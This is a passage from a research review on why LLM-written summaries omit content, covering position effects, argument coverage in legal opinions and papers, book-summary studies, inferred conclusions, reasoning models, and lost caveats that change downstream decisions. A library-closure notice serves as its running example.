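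Two other measures, one of word overlap and one of entailment, showed no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Ma attributes the order effect to the model adopting the vocabulary and framing of the first article. If so, order may change the slant of a summary more than the facts it includes. Testing this would require a list of facts from each article.

### Which arguments survive

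Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, did use such lists. ARC stands for Argument Representation Coverage, and it scores a summary by the parts of an argument it keeps. In 1,049 legal opinions, the parts are issues (the legal questions), reasons and conclusions. In 40 computer graphics papers, they are the authors' own claims, background claims and data. GPT-4o splits each important part into atomic facts, and an LLM judge labels each fact as covered, missing or wrong. The score is

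$$\text{ARC}_{\text{score}}(S) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \frac{\text{facts of } r \text{ that } S \text{ covers}}{\text{all facts of } r}$$

where $S$ is the summary and $R$ is the set of important argument parts.

The library notice can be scored this way by treating the vote as the conclusion and the repair bill and the saving as two reasons. Summary B includes all three facts about the vote and the one fact about the repair bill, but only one of the three facts about the saving, omitting the sale and the deadline. Its score is (1 + 1 + 1/3) / 3, or about 0.78. F6 would not affect the score because no sentence in the notice states it.

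Elaraby and Litman tested eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all small by current standards. On a subset of 100 legal opinions, the best model scored 0.68 and the human summaries 0.99. The human score is mainly a check that the judge works, because the human summaries determine which arguments count as important. On the graphics papers, where readers had rated the importance of sentences separately, the best model scored 0.80 and the human summaries 0.84. In the same 100 legal opinions, each model omitted between 36% and 56% of the important facts and got only 2% to 5% wrong.

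One likely reason for the difference between the two kinds of text is that arguments are spread more thinly in legal opinions. Argument sentences make up under 8% of a legal opinion but about two-thirds of its human summary. In the graphics papers, about 74% of the text contains some part of an argument, so a model is much less likely to miss the arguments entirely.

Position mattered in the legal opinions too. The models drew mostly on the start and end, while the human summaries followed no fixed pattern. Summaries tended to score lower when the important arguments came later on average, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.37 (not all statistically significant). These correlations may understate the effect of position, because they measure a steady decline from start to end and can miss a dip in the middle. In the graphics papers, the important content was roughly where the models tended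 to draw from, and the correlations were weak and mostly not significant.

Omission also depended on the kind of content. Summaries of legal opinions covered conclusions better than issues and reasons, even when Elaraby and Litman compared passages of similar length and looked only at opinions with most arguments near the start or the end. Summaries of the graphics papers covered background claims worst.

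### Newer long-context models

Position effects in question answering have shrunk greatly. Li and colleagues put the document containing the answer at five different positions among 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested. With 500 questions at each position, some gap would appear by chance, though most models still did slightly better when the document was at the start or end. In Arabic, the gap for DeepSeek-V4 was over 6 points. Results varied less by position when models reasoned at length before answering. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work in which position bias became marginal in realistic retrieval tasks.

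But a request for a summary, unlike a question, doesn't specify what to look for. A model that could easily answer "What does the saving depend on?" might still leave the answer out of its summary of the council's meeting pack.

The best recent evidence on summaries comes from *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton et al., 2026), which compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The novels averaged about 147,000 tokens and 32 chapters. An LLM matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described, and its matches agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators (F1, which combines precision and recall, was 80 out of 100).

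| Summary writer | Chapters with no matching sentence | Average position of matched chapters (0 = start, 1 = end) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 22% | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35b) | 36% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9b) | 45% | 0.54 |

The model figures are averages over four prompts, two of which gave only the title and author. Across all nine models, supplying the full text reduced the share of skipped chapters from 42% to 27%.

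GPT 5.4 skipped fewer chapters than the Wikipedia editors did, but its summaries were about 20% longer. One matching sentence is enough for a chapter to count as covered, so the result doesn't show whether secondary points within each chapter survived.

The models put more weight on endings than people did, especially when they had the full text rather than just the title. This emphasis therefore seems to come from how they process the text, not from what they remember about the book. A difference of 0.03 in average position is only about one chapter in a 32-chapter novel, but for GPT 5.4 much of the difference comes from a spike in attention to the final part.

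So summaries still show a position effect, and for novels it now favours the end more than the beginning. It is harder to say how much the effect has shrunk, because the earlier studies used different kinds of text and different measures.

Tests that count many separate points are more relevant to omissions. *Summary of a Haystack*, a 2024 dataset that Wan and colleagues also used, has 100 documents per summary, with about 88,000 words in total. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) includes a newer coverage test on long documents with images. GPT-5's summaries conveyed 90% of the atomic claims overall, but the share fell for documents of 64,000 tokens. LLM judges gave the leading commercial models high overall marks on the same test, so a high mark from a judge does not rule out missing claims.

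### Points that have to be joined

One possible remedy for position effects is hierarchical merging, which splits the source into parts, summarises each part and merges the summaries, so that no passage is deep inside a long input. Ravaut and colleagues found it promising, especially for scientific papers, but Wan and colleagues found that it made summaries less faithful.

Splitting also makes it harder to join scattered points. In the council's pack, a summary of the transport report could reasonably leave out one withdrawn bus. The model that merges the partial summaries would then have no mention of the bus to connect to the library. Summarizing the whole pack at once avoids this but brings back the position effects.

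In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) used hierarchical merging to summarize 26 books, averaging 121,000 tokens, for what they describe as the first large human evaluation of faithfulness and content selection in book summaries. Paying people to read whole novels would have cost too much, so they recruited 14 readers who had already read recent books for pleasure. The books came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each reader checked the claims in five summaries per book, one from each model, and commented freely on each summary.

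| Model | Tokens read at once | Claims rated faithful | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% |

These models are long out of date, but comparing the columns is still useful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were equally faithful, yet readers complained about omissions much more often with GPT-4 Turbo. Processing more of the book at once did not reliably help. Claude 3 Opus processed the most at once and did best, but GPT-4 Turbo processed about 50 times as much at once as GPT-4 and did worse.

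Kim and colleagues sorted the omissions into characters, events, details, relationships and themes. Key events were missing from 33% to 65% of summaries, depending on the model, and significant details from 17% to 39%. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral left out a crucial character in 23% of their summaries. The true rates are probably higher, because readers mentioned what struck them and did not list every omission. Readers also noticed too much emphasis on endings in at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries, a tendency that Hicke and colleagues also measured in newer models.

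Themes are the clearest case of content that a reader has to assemble. One FABLES reader struggled to find a quotation to support the claim that a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism", because themes were more often implicit than explicit. Another could have used 20 or 30 quotations for a single broad claim. But the categories don't separate events in a single scene from those that a reader pieces together over many chapters. FABLES therefore shows that book summaries omit a lot, but not how much they omit because of a failure to connect information from different parts of the book.

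Comparing summaries written from a book's full text with summaries written from memory gives some indirect evidence. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 25 classics, such as *Jane Eyre* and *Ulysses*. Each model wrote five summaries of each kind for every book. An LLM judge compared all 25 pairings of a full-text summary with a memory summary and gave a point to the more complete one, so a book's score ran from −25 (the full-text summary was always better) to 25 (the memory summary was always better).

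The average score was negative for every combination of writer and judge, and many books scored below −20. But for some books, the summaries written from memory were judged better. *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, and *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 in some combinations. Fu and colleagues suggest that summarizing a book as long as *Monte Cristo* from memory avoids the lost-in-the-middle problem.

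Another explanation is that the model has learned from many summaries and study guides written by people who had already worked out how the plot fits together. Some failures were more basic. Gemini tended to go through a text chapter by chapter, and a few of its summaries of *The Divine Comedy*, which has many chapters, were incomplete.

The exceptions also depend on how reliable the judges are. The judging prompt always put the summary from memory first, and LLM judges often prefer the first option. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. This bias would have favoured the summaries from memory, so the overall win for the full text is probably sound. The wins for summaries from memory are less certain, although a manual check of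 some summaries of the four most unusual books generally supported the judges' verdicts.

One small result suggests what goes wrong when a model has to combine material. Hicke and colleagues examined the attention of Qwen 3.5 (9b) as it summarised four novels. For *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the summary sentence described the chapter that received the most attention 86% to 95% of the time. For *Rookwood*, which has 51, it did so only 25% to 33% of the time. Length isn't the only factor, since the figures for *Kim*, which has 15 chapters, were 41% and 70%.

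Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when it reasoned first. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. Part of the benefit of reasoning may come from combining documents, not just finding the right one.

### Omissions at every position

In dialogues, Zou and colleagues found omitted content at all positions. If position were the main cause of omissions, they would cluster in the middle of a source, or at least away from its beginning. Ravaut and colleagues' results also suggest that position is not the main cause in dialogues. Of the four combinations of model and dataset in which the model's summaries drew on the source in much the same pattern as human ones, three involved a dataset of short chat conversations.

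This is good evidence that something besides position causes omissions, but it doesn't rule out a position effect. The number of omissions in each part of a text depends on how much important content that part contains and how likely the model is to drop it. Suppose a conversation has ten important points in its first half and five in its second, and a summary drops two from each. The omissions are evenly spread, but a point in the second half was twice as likely to be dropped (40% versus 20%). Short chats are also a weak test of a problem that grows with length.

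In the legal opinions, conclusions were still more likely than reasons to be included when Elaraby and Litman controlled for position, so what a model includes depends on the kind of content as well as where it appears. Moving the December condition from page 150 of the council's pack to page 1 would probably improve its chances of being included, but a model that ranks conditions low could still leave it out.

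## Why content that must be inferred is left out

Moving a sentence to page 1 cannot help with F6, that residents without a car lose practical access to a library, because no sentence in the library notice states it. A summariser has to infer F6 and then judge it important enough to include. Most studies test only one of these steps, so finding where a point like F6 gets lost takes several studies.

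### Paraphrases, generalisations and conclusions

In 2002 Hongyan Jing listed six things people do when they turn source sentences into summary sentences: they shorten sentences, combine them, change the grammar, substitute synonyms, make phrases more general or more specific, and change the order. The list does not include writing something that the source never states. Zeweniuk and colleagues, who cite Jing's study as the closest to their own, added this and call it a conclusion.

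In a paraphrase, unlike the other two types, each passage entails the other. Zeweniuk and colleagues separate generalisations from conclusions by asking whether the two passages describe the same event. The table applies both tests to their example of the brothers' deaths, where the source sentence is "Investigators are trying to piece together what led to the deaths".

| Type | Does the summary entail the source? | Same event? | Example |
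|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Yes | Yes | "Investigators are attempting to figure out how the deaths occurred" |
| Generalisation | No | Yes | "Investigators are working on a case" |
| Conclusion | No | No | "Mystery surrounds the death of two brothers" |

"Working on a case" still describes the investigation, in less detail. "Mystery" describes the resulting situation, which the source sentence doesn't mention. "Two brothers" isn't in the source sentence either, but the annotator removed unmatched details like this before choosing a type.

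In the library notice, "The council has agreed to close a library" would be a generalisation of the first sentence. F6 is a conclusion because it is about residents' access rather than the vote or the bus.

The boundary is not always this clear. One restaurant reviewer waited over 20 minutes, and the human-written summary includes the complaint that the food takes too long to come out. The annotator called this a generalisation, but one long wait doesn't strictly entail that the food is usually slow. Another annotator might reasonably have called it a conclusion, or unsupported.

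### How often people draw conclusions

The study used three datasets in which earlier researchers had matched passages in human-written summaries to passages in the sources. DUC and MultiNews contain news, and FewSum contains reviews of businesses. An expert annotator classified 901 of these matched pairs, from 45 summaries. The table shows the average share of each type in a summary.

| Type | News (DUC) | News (MultiNews) | Reviews (FewSum) |
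|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 65.3% | 60.6% | 55.8% |
| Generalisation | 13.8% | 12.5% | 20.3% |
| Conclusion | 11.1% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| Not aligned | 9.8% | 10.7% | 14.1% |

Generalisations and conclusions together make up 25% to 30% of the passages. Reviews have the most generalisations, probably because a summary of many customers' experiences must leave out the details of each one.

A second annotator repeated the work on three summaries, one from each dataset. The two annotators agreed on 81.5% of the classifications when both worked from the same trimmed passages, and on 69.2% when the second annotator also did the trimming. Because most passages are paraphrases, two people assigning labels at random in these proportions would agree about 40% of the time. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, though this conclusion is based on only three summaries.

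Two of the rules probably make conclusions look rarer than they are. When a summary passage matched several source passages, the annotator recorded the simplest type, assuming the writer had done no more work than necessary. The annotator also judged each pair separately. If a statement follows from two source passages together but from neither alone, every pair fails the entailment test and the statement is labelled "not aligned".

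The same would happen to F6, because neither "The nearest other library is four miles away" nor the sentence about the bus entails it. Some of the 10% to 14% of passages in the last row may therefore be conclusions the writer drew from several places. Zeweniuk and colleagues acknowledge this but don't estimate how many.

### How often systems match them

The same researchers then tested two general-purpose LLMs, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, and PRIMERA, an older model trained specifically to summarise sets of documents. They used 26 topics, 10 each from MultiNews and FewSum and 6 from DUC. An annotator split each human summary into standalone facts and marked the ones that the system's summary also contained, a procedure adapted from the Pyramid method of scoring content.

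| System | Paraphrases matched | Generalisations matched | Conclusions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.0% | 34.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.6% | 35.5% | 33.1% |
| PRIMERA | 35.1% | 16.7% | 0.0% |

The middle column doesn't fit well with the obvious explanation that models are bad at inference. Generalising takes very little inference, since the writer only has to leave out detail, yet the two LLMs matched generalisations hardly more often than conclusions. Part of the gap may be because two writers rarely choose the same level of detail. In one human summary, Democrats argued that it was too soon to scale back a programme, while in the system's summary they argued against the cuts because many families still depended on it. Zeweniuk and colleagues give this as an example of a system selecting the same information but writing something too different to count as a match.

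The figures for single datasets are erratic. On the six DUC topics, GPT-4o mini matched 66.7% of the conclusions and Llama 3 matched none, which suggests there were only a few to match. On MultiNews, Llama 3 matched 42.0% of conclusions and 46.9% of paraphrases, a gap of only 4.9 points, while the gap for GPT-4o mini was 22 points.

The bigger limitation is that the test measured whether a system drew the same conclusions as one human writer. A summary full of sensible conclusions would score zero if the writer had drawn different ones. The study also has no human baseline, and a second person summarising the same articles might have matched only half of the first one's conclusions, or fewer. Zeweniuk and colleagues say that their results don't show whether the systems' summaries contain conclusions. All three models are also far behind current ones.

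The low match rate for conclusions has at least three possible explanations. The models may be unable to make the inference. They may be able to make it but not do so when asked only for a summary. Or they may infer something different from what the human writer inferred.

### Can models make the inference?

*Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies* (Stramiglio, Schimmenti and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of short biographies, one that states a fact about a person and one that only implies it. GPT-4o wrote a pair for each of 10,000 people from Wikidata, a public database, using one fact about each person, such as an occupation. For example, the explicit biography of Vincent Rodriguez III calls him "a famous television actor", while the implicit one describes him as "showcasing his talent in various television productions".

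GPT-4o mini then answered a question about the chosen fact. Implicit wording made this harder: the model gave no answer for 14.6% of the implicit biographies and 1.3% of the explicit ones, and its answers to the implicit ones were further in meaning from the correct answer. Still, it answered about 85% of the time when the fact was implicit, while its summaries matched only 30.9% of human conclusions. Not all of those answers were right, and the biographies are much easier than a set of news articles (the Rodriguez example is close to a paraphrase). Even so, the contrast suggests that inability to infer doesn't fully explain why summaries leave this content out.

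In the second part of the study, Stramiglio and colleagues investigated where the difficulty comes from. They trained three small models, with 1.2 to 1.8 billion parameters, to pick a person's occupation from five options such as film actor and stage actor. Models trained only on explicit biographies scored 88% to 89% on new explicit ones, but 58% to 72% on implicit ones. After training on both kinds, they scored 91% to 93% on the implicit ones. The researchers conclude that models struggle with implicit text mainly because they have seen too little of it in training, rather than because of a limit in their design.

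That may be right, but GPT-4o wrote all the implicit texts used for both training and testing. The small models could have learned how GPT-4o usually hints at "television actor" without getting better at inference in general. Implicit texts by another writer, or about something other than occupations, would have been a harder test.

There now seems to be little doubt that larger models can combine facts stated in a short text. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 11 open models two relationships among three entities, such as family ties or who is older than whom, and asked about a relationship that these implied. In most of the 14 settings, the sufficiently large models answered reliably, even with entity names they had not seen before.

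Models have also improved quickly at harder inference. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) turned a detective board game into a test of solving cases from written evidence. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the lower quartile of a group of computer science undergraduates to the level of the top 14%. The paper predicted that the best models would reach the test's ceiling by the end of 2026. But models did worse when the evidence was spread over longer texts, even though these were far shorter than the models' input limits. F6 would therefore be easier to infer from the 61-word notice than from a 300-page council pack.

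It is less certain that models have the everyday knowledge some inferences require. *Hey, guess what* (2026) examined what readers infer about how typical an event is when someone describes it. Human readers relied partly on common sense about what usually happens. Models from five families sometimes responded to the same cues as people, but knowing what is typical was "a much bigger hurdle than expected". The events were all fairly common in an average American life, so the missing knowledge was not obscure. F6 also requires everyday knowledge, about how people without cars get around, but this is written about often enough that a large model very likely has it.

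### Models asked to list what is implied

If models can infer but don't when they summarise, they should infer when explicitly asked to. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, gave Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini 30 short English texts, half describing social situations and half simple events. They asked each model to list what the text conveys as statements with a subject, a relation and an object, for example that Todd *is* athletic. They also asked it to infer as much as possible, including people's intentions and feelings, what must have happened before and what would follow.

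The model then had to challenge each of its inferences and discard or correct any that lacked support. The researchers showed the results to university students and paid crowd workers, who judged the statements and added missing ones. After attention checks, 280 annotators remained.

People accepted most of the statements. They also added a great many, as the medians per text show.

| Texts | Model | Statements by the model | Additions by people |
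|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | Mistral Large 2 | 9 | 13 |
| Social situations | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 16 |
| Simple events | Mistral Large 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Simple events | GPT-4o mini | 5 | 6 |

This comparison somewhat favors people. About 34 students saw each social text for each model, and about 12 crowd workers saw each of the other texts. The additions presumably pool everyone's suggestions, so the researchers compared one run of a model with a small crowd. Thirty-four runs of the model would also have produced a longer list than one run did.

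People often added preconditions, consequences and personal attributes. F6 is a consequence, a kind of inference that these models tended to leave out even when the instructions asked for it.

De Santis and colleagues also checked whether the models had generated the missing points and then rejected them. Only 2% to 13% of the additions matched a statement that the model had discarded. The models were too strict on the social texts, where Mistral rejected 22.5% of the statements shown to annotators and people rejected 7.0%. On the simple events, the difference in strictness was not statistically significant. People were stricter there than on the social texts, perhaps because the simple events gave them less information. The reason could also be a difference between students and crowd workers, since each group saw only one kind of text.

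The models also often left the order of events undecided. On the social texts, they answered "no clear relation" to 33.3% of questions about which of two events came first, while a majority of annotators chose that answer for 6.7%. Some of the orderings the models missed required only common sense about how such events usually unfold.

This complicates the idea that models can infer but aren't asked to. A model may accept an inference that someone proposes, and correctly answer a question about it, yet still not produce it when given a text and an open instruction, as in summarization. The two models are old by the standards of late 2026, though, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer ones.

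### Reasoning models

Newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which should help with content that takes several steps to infer. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested this on 40 open models and seven closed ones, varying only how much each model reasoned. A typical item gave the sentence "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. Most listeners would infer this, although the sentence is still logically true if all of them play.

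More reasoning made 30 of the 40 open models read "some", "or" or both more literally. GPT-5 was 20.6 percentage points less likely to infer "not all" from "some" at high effort than at minimal effort. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved 8.9 points the other way, and the direction for Claude models depended on the answer format.

The researchers also cut off the reasoning at various points and forced an answer. Qwen3-8B inferred "not all" in 35.8% of cases with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens of reasoning, and 1.1% by the end. The model often gave the ordinary reading at first, then switched to what the sentence strictly entails.

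A summariser that worked this way might infer F6 and then drop it, because a fit resident could cycle the four miles. But F6 depends on the situation rather than on the meaning of a single word, and models mostly got better at inferences from context when they reasoned more. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. On this evidence, reasoning is more likely to help with F6 than to suppress it. However, Kou and colleagues tested how models interpret sentences, not what they include when they write.

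*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared three reasoning models (o1, o3 and GPT-5) with GPT-4.1, prompted in various ways, on 100 documents from each of eight datasets. The reasoning models' summaries stayed relatively close to the source's wording, which would be unexpected if the models used their extra reasoning to draw conclusions.

More reasoning didn't bring the summaries closer to the human-written references either. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high, similarity to the references stayed about the same and the automatic faithfulness scores fell. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave mixed results. For scientific papers, its word overlap with the references fell from 0.228 with no reasoning to 0.195 with the largest reasoning allowance, and similarity in meaning hardly changed.

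Yuan and Zhang take the fall in GPT-5's faithfulness as a sign of "over-thinking", in which the model fills gaps that the source doesn't have. They may be right, but automatic faithfulness scores also penalise valid inferences, which could account for some of the fall. The similarity scores are too coarse to show which explanation is right, since a single sentence like F6 would hardly change them.

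Human raters were more favourable to GPT-5, giving it the highest completeness score of the five systems they compared, 4.48 out of 5, but also the lowest score for conciseness. The least complete, at 2.77, was a two-step method in which GPT-4.1 first extracted the important sentences and then used them to help write a summary. Like summarising a long source in parts, extracting sentences first risks losing implicit content, because a premise such as the withdrawn bus may look too minor to extract.

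### When models infer something else

Models go beyond what the source states. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. They checked whether the summaries turned results about a specific group into claims about people in general, changed the past tense to the present, or turned findings into recommendations.

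Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad claim. Of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts, 65 did, and 80 did when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models' summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they contained broad claims. For full articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT models and DeepSeek as in experts' summaries of the same articles.

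These broad claims are not generalisations in Zeweniuk and colleagues' sense. A report that 75% of the patients in a trial improved entails the vaguer statement "Some patients improved", but not "The drug helps patients", which claims more than the trial found. So the models made inferences without being asked to, but often ones that the source doesn't support. This counts against the idea that a plain request for a summary keeps models from inferring.

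Models show a similar tendency when interpreting conversations. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) tested 12 models on questions whose implied meaning depends on the situation. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren report that the models frequently chose readings that people found too strong or poorly supported by the context.

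On the 400 hardest items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, GPT-5 scored 62%, and people averaged 88%. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed and treated the majority's choice as correct. If the human average comes from the same annotators, it could not have been below 80%. The researchers also chose many of the hard items because people had disagreed with GPT-4o's original answer, which makes the set harder for any model that resembles GPT-4o.

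Systems can also differ from people in what they generalise. *SAUCE* (2026), a study of conversation summaries, found that GPT-4o compressed specific statements into more generic wording, while Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-R1 tended to keep the specific words. GPT-4o's summaries scored high on faithfulness and lower on coverage. If a model generalises a statement that the human writer kept specific, an annotator may count this as a missed paraphrase, even though the model selected the same information.

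### Working out F6

To infer F6 from the notice, a model has to resolve "the two" in the last sentence to the two libraries. It then has to combine three facts: Mill Street is closing, the nearest alternative is four miles away, and the bus between them no longer runs. It also needs the everyday knowledge that an eight-mile round trip is too far for most people to walk and that people without a car usually depend on buses. Finally, it has to select this consequence over the others that follow from the notice.

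Combining the information is probably the easy part for a current model when the text is this short. The model is a little less certain to have the everyday knowledge it needs. It seems most likely to fail at choosing what to include, because the notice doesn't mark F6 as important, and models left out many consequences even when De Santis and colleagues asked for them. In the council's 300-page pack, combining the information would become difficult too.

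A summary might also contain a different conclusion in place of F6. "The closure reflects pressure on the council's finances" is a plausible reading of the repair bill and the saving. "The council should consider a replacement bus" is a recommendation that nobody in the notice makes. "Residents will have to travel further to reach a library" is the most awkward case, because it is correct and comes from some of the same sentences as F6. An annotator might well mark F6 as missing, since the summary doesn't indicate who is worst affected.

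It would be fairly easy to find out which explanation applies to a given model. After the model writes a summary without F6, a researcher could ask it what the closure will mean for residents, and then whether someone without a car could still get to a library. A model that fails the second question can't make the inference. One that answers only the second question can confirm F6 but doesn't come up with it. If the model answers both, it could make the inference but left it out of the summary or included a different one instead. Zeweniuk and colleagues' 26 topics would suit this test because an annotator has already marked the conclusions that people drew.

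## The loss of caveats, conditions and minority views

A summary that leaves out F6 is less useful, but every sentence in it can still be true. Leaving out F4 (the saving depends on a sale by December) changes the meaning of F3 (closure should save £90,000 a year). Summary B therefore makes a stronger claim than the library notice, although all its words come from the notice.

Leaving out a condition can mislead anyone who has to act on a figure. Suppose a council will save £90,000 a year if a sale goes through by December, and nothing otherwise. A finance officer who reads the condition and thinks the sale is 60% likely would expect to save £54,000 a year. If the summary omits the condition, the officer would budget for the full £90,000.

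Other qualifiers limit how certain a claim is, which people it covers, or how many people are said to agree with it. Removing one makes the claim stronger or broader.

### Decisions that change after compression

Lee and colleagues measured how often compression changes a decision. They used GPT-5.4-mini to compress 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large US companies and 297 transcripts of calls with investors into 20 bullet points each, about 4% of the original length. A second model, the decision model, read either the source or the bullets and gave probabilities that the text pointed to a quarterly return below −5% ("bear"), above +5% ("bull") or in between ("neutral").

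A compressed text has high information fidelity if it leaves the decision model with nearly the same probabilities as the source does. The flip rate is the share of documents whose most probable label changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of documents for which } \hat{v}_c \text{ differs from } \hat{v}_s}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of documents, and $\hat{v}_s$ and $\hat{v}_c$ are the most probable labels after reading the source and the compressed text. The total variation distance (TVD) also registers smaller shifts:

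$$d_{\text{TV}}(p_c, p_s) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} \left|p_c(v) - p_s(v)\right|$$

where $p_s(v)$ and $p_c(v)$ are the probabilities of label $v$, averaged over three readings.

The same measures would work for the library. Suppose a model that reads the notice assigns probabilities of 0.3 to budgeting for the saving now, 0.5 to waiting, and 0.2 to ignoring it. After reading summary B, it assigns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The TVD is half the sum of the absolute changes (0.4, 0.3 and 0.1), or 0.4, and the decision flips from waiting to budgeting.

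Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some flips would occur even without compression. To measure these, the researchers had the decision models read the original sources again. The table gives averages for two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| What the decision model read | Filings: flips | Filings: TVD | Calls: flips | Calls: TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
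| The source again | 7.0% | 0.050 | 5.7% | 0.041 |
| One-shot summary | 31.5% | 0.153 | 24.9% | 0.128 |
| Summary prompted to keep context | 21.2% | 0.096 | 22.1% | 0.111 |
| Audited choice of two such summaries | 19.5% | 0.096 | 19.9% | 0.106 |

To find out what the summaries had lost, the researchers had an LLM split each source into atomic facts and label each one as headline, context or boilerplate. Headline facts give the main investment signal, and context facts, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting evidence, affect how to read it. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the one-shot summaries.

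They then added omitted facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. Adding context facts restored the original decision for 37% of the filings. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it for 16% to 19%, no doubt partly because some flips were noise. For the calls, which are shorter and lost less context, context facts restored the decision in 33% of cases, and boilerplate or random facts in 19% to 27%.

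So missing context probably caused a good share of the flips. But the added facts took the summaries over their length limit, so restoring them helps explain the flips but isn't a practical way to prevent them. The labelling rules also counted as context any fact that combined a result with its qualifier, so some of the restored facts contained headline information too.

The one-shot prompt may have made the problem worse. It required exactly one fact per bullet, so a result and its caveat could need two of the 20 bullets. The context prompt instead called for one "decision-relevant point" per bullet and instructed the model to keep the comparison that gave each number its meaning. It also specified that the bullets would be used for a bear, neutral or bull judgement and instructed the model to preserve the direction of that judgement. Some of the improvement could come from specifying the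 type of decision in advance.

For the audited version, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each wrote a summary with the context prompt. An agent searched the source for points on which the two differed and chose the summary that overclaimed less. For a call by the defence company Lockheed Martin, one summary named the Golden Dome missile-defence project as a main source of "new upside". The other included management's warning that the opportunity could not yet be quantified. The agent chose the second summary, which led to the same neutral decision as the source, while the first led to a bull decision. Auditing clearly beat the one-shot prompt on filings, but its advantage over the context prompt alone was not statistically significant.

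Even the best method changed about a fifth of the decisions, and flips stayed well above the rereading rate when the limit rose to 40 bullets. Models made all of these decisions, though, and human analysts might notice a missing caveat or already know about it.

A summary can also preserve the decision its source supports without that decision being a good one. When Lee and colleagues tried the method in a commercial forecasting product, forecasts from the audited summaries matched later returns 8.3% better than forecasts from the full documents, so compression apparently removed some unhelpful content.

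### Scientific findings that lose their limits

Scientific results apply to particular people, doses and periods, and summaries often drop these limits. One trial in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the period.

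The study used 200 abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and 100 full medical articles. Two experts recorded whether each text contained a broad claim, and a third, who didn't know who had written the texts, checked a sample and largely agreed. For the 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 contained a broad claim, a plain request for a summary gave these results:

| Model | Summaries with a broad claim (of 100) |
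|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 46 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 |

At most 5 of each of these models' 100 summaries were narrower than the abstract. Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies raised DeepSeek's count of broader summaries from 46 to 87 but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31 to 24. Summarising an article doesn't have to broaden it, since the expert summaries used as the human comparison were not significantly broader than the articles.

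The coding was strict enough that when DeepSeek wrote that bariatric surgery "is associated" with less cancer, where the abstract had "was associated", this counted as a broader claim. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study treats every such departure as an error, regardless of whether the inference was reasonable. In his view, abstracts are unusually cautious, but readers expect a summary to include some interpretation.

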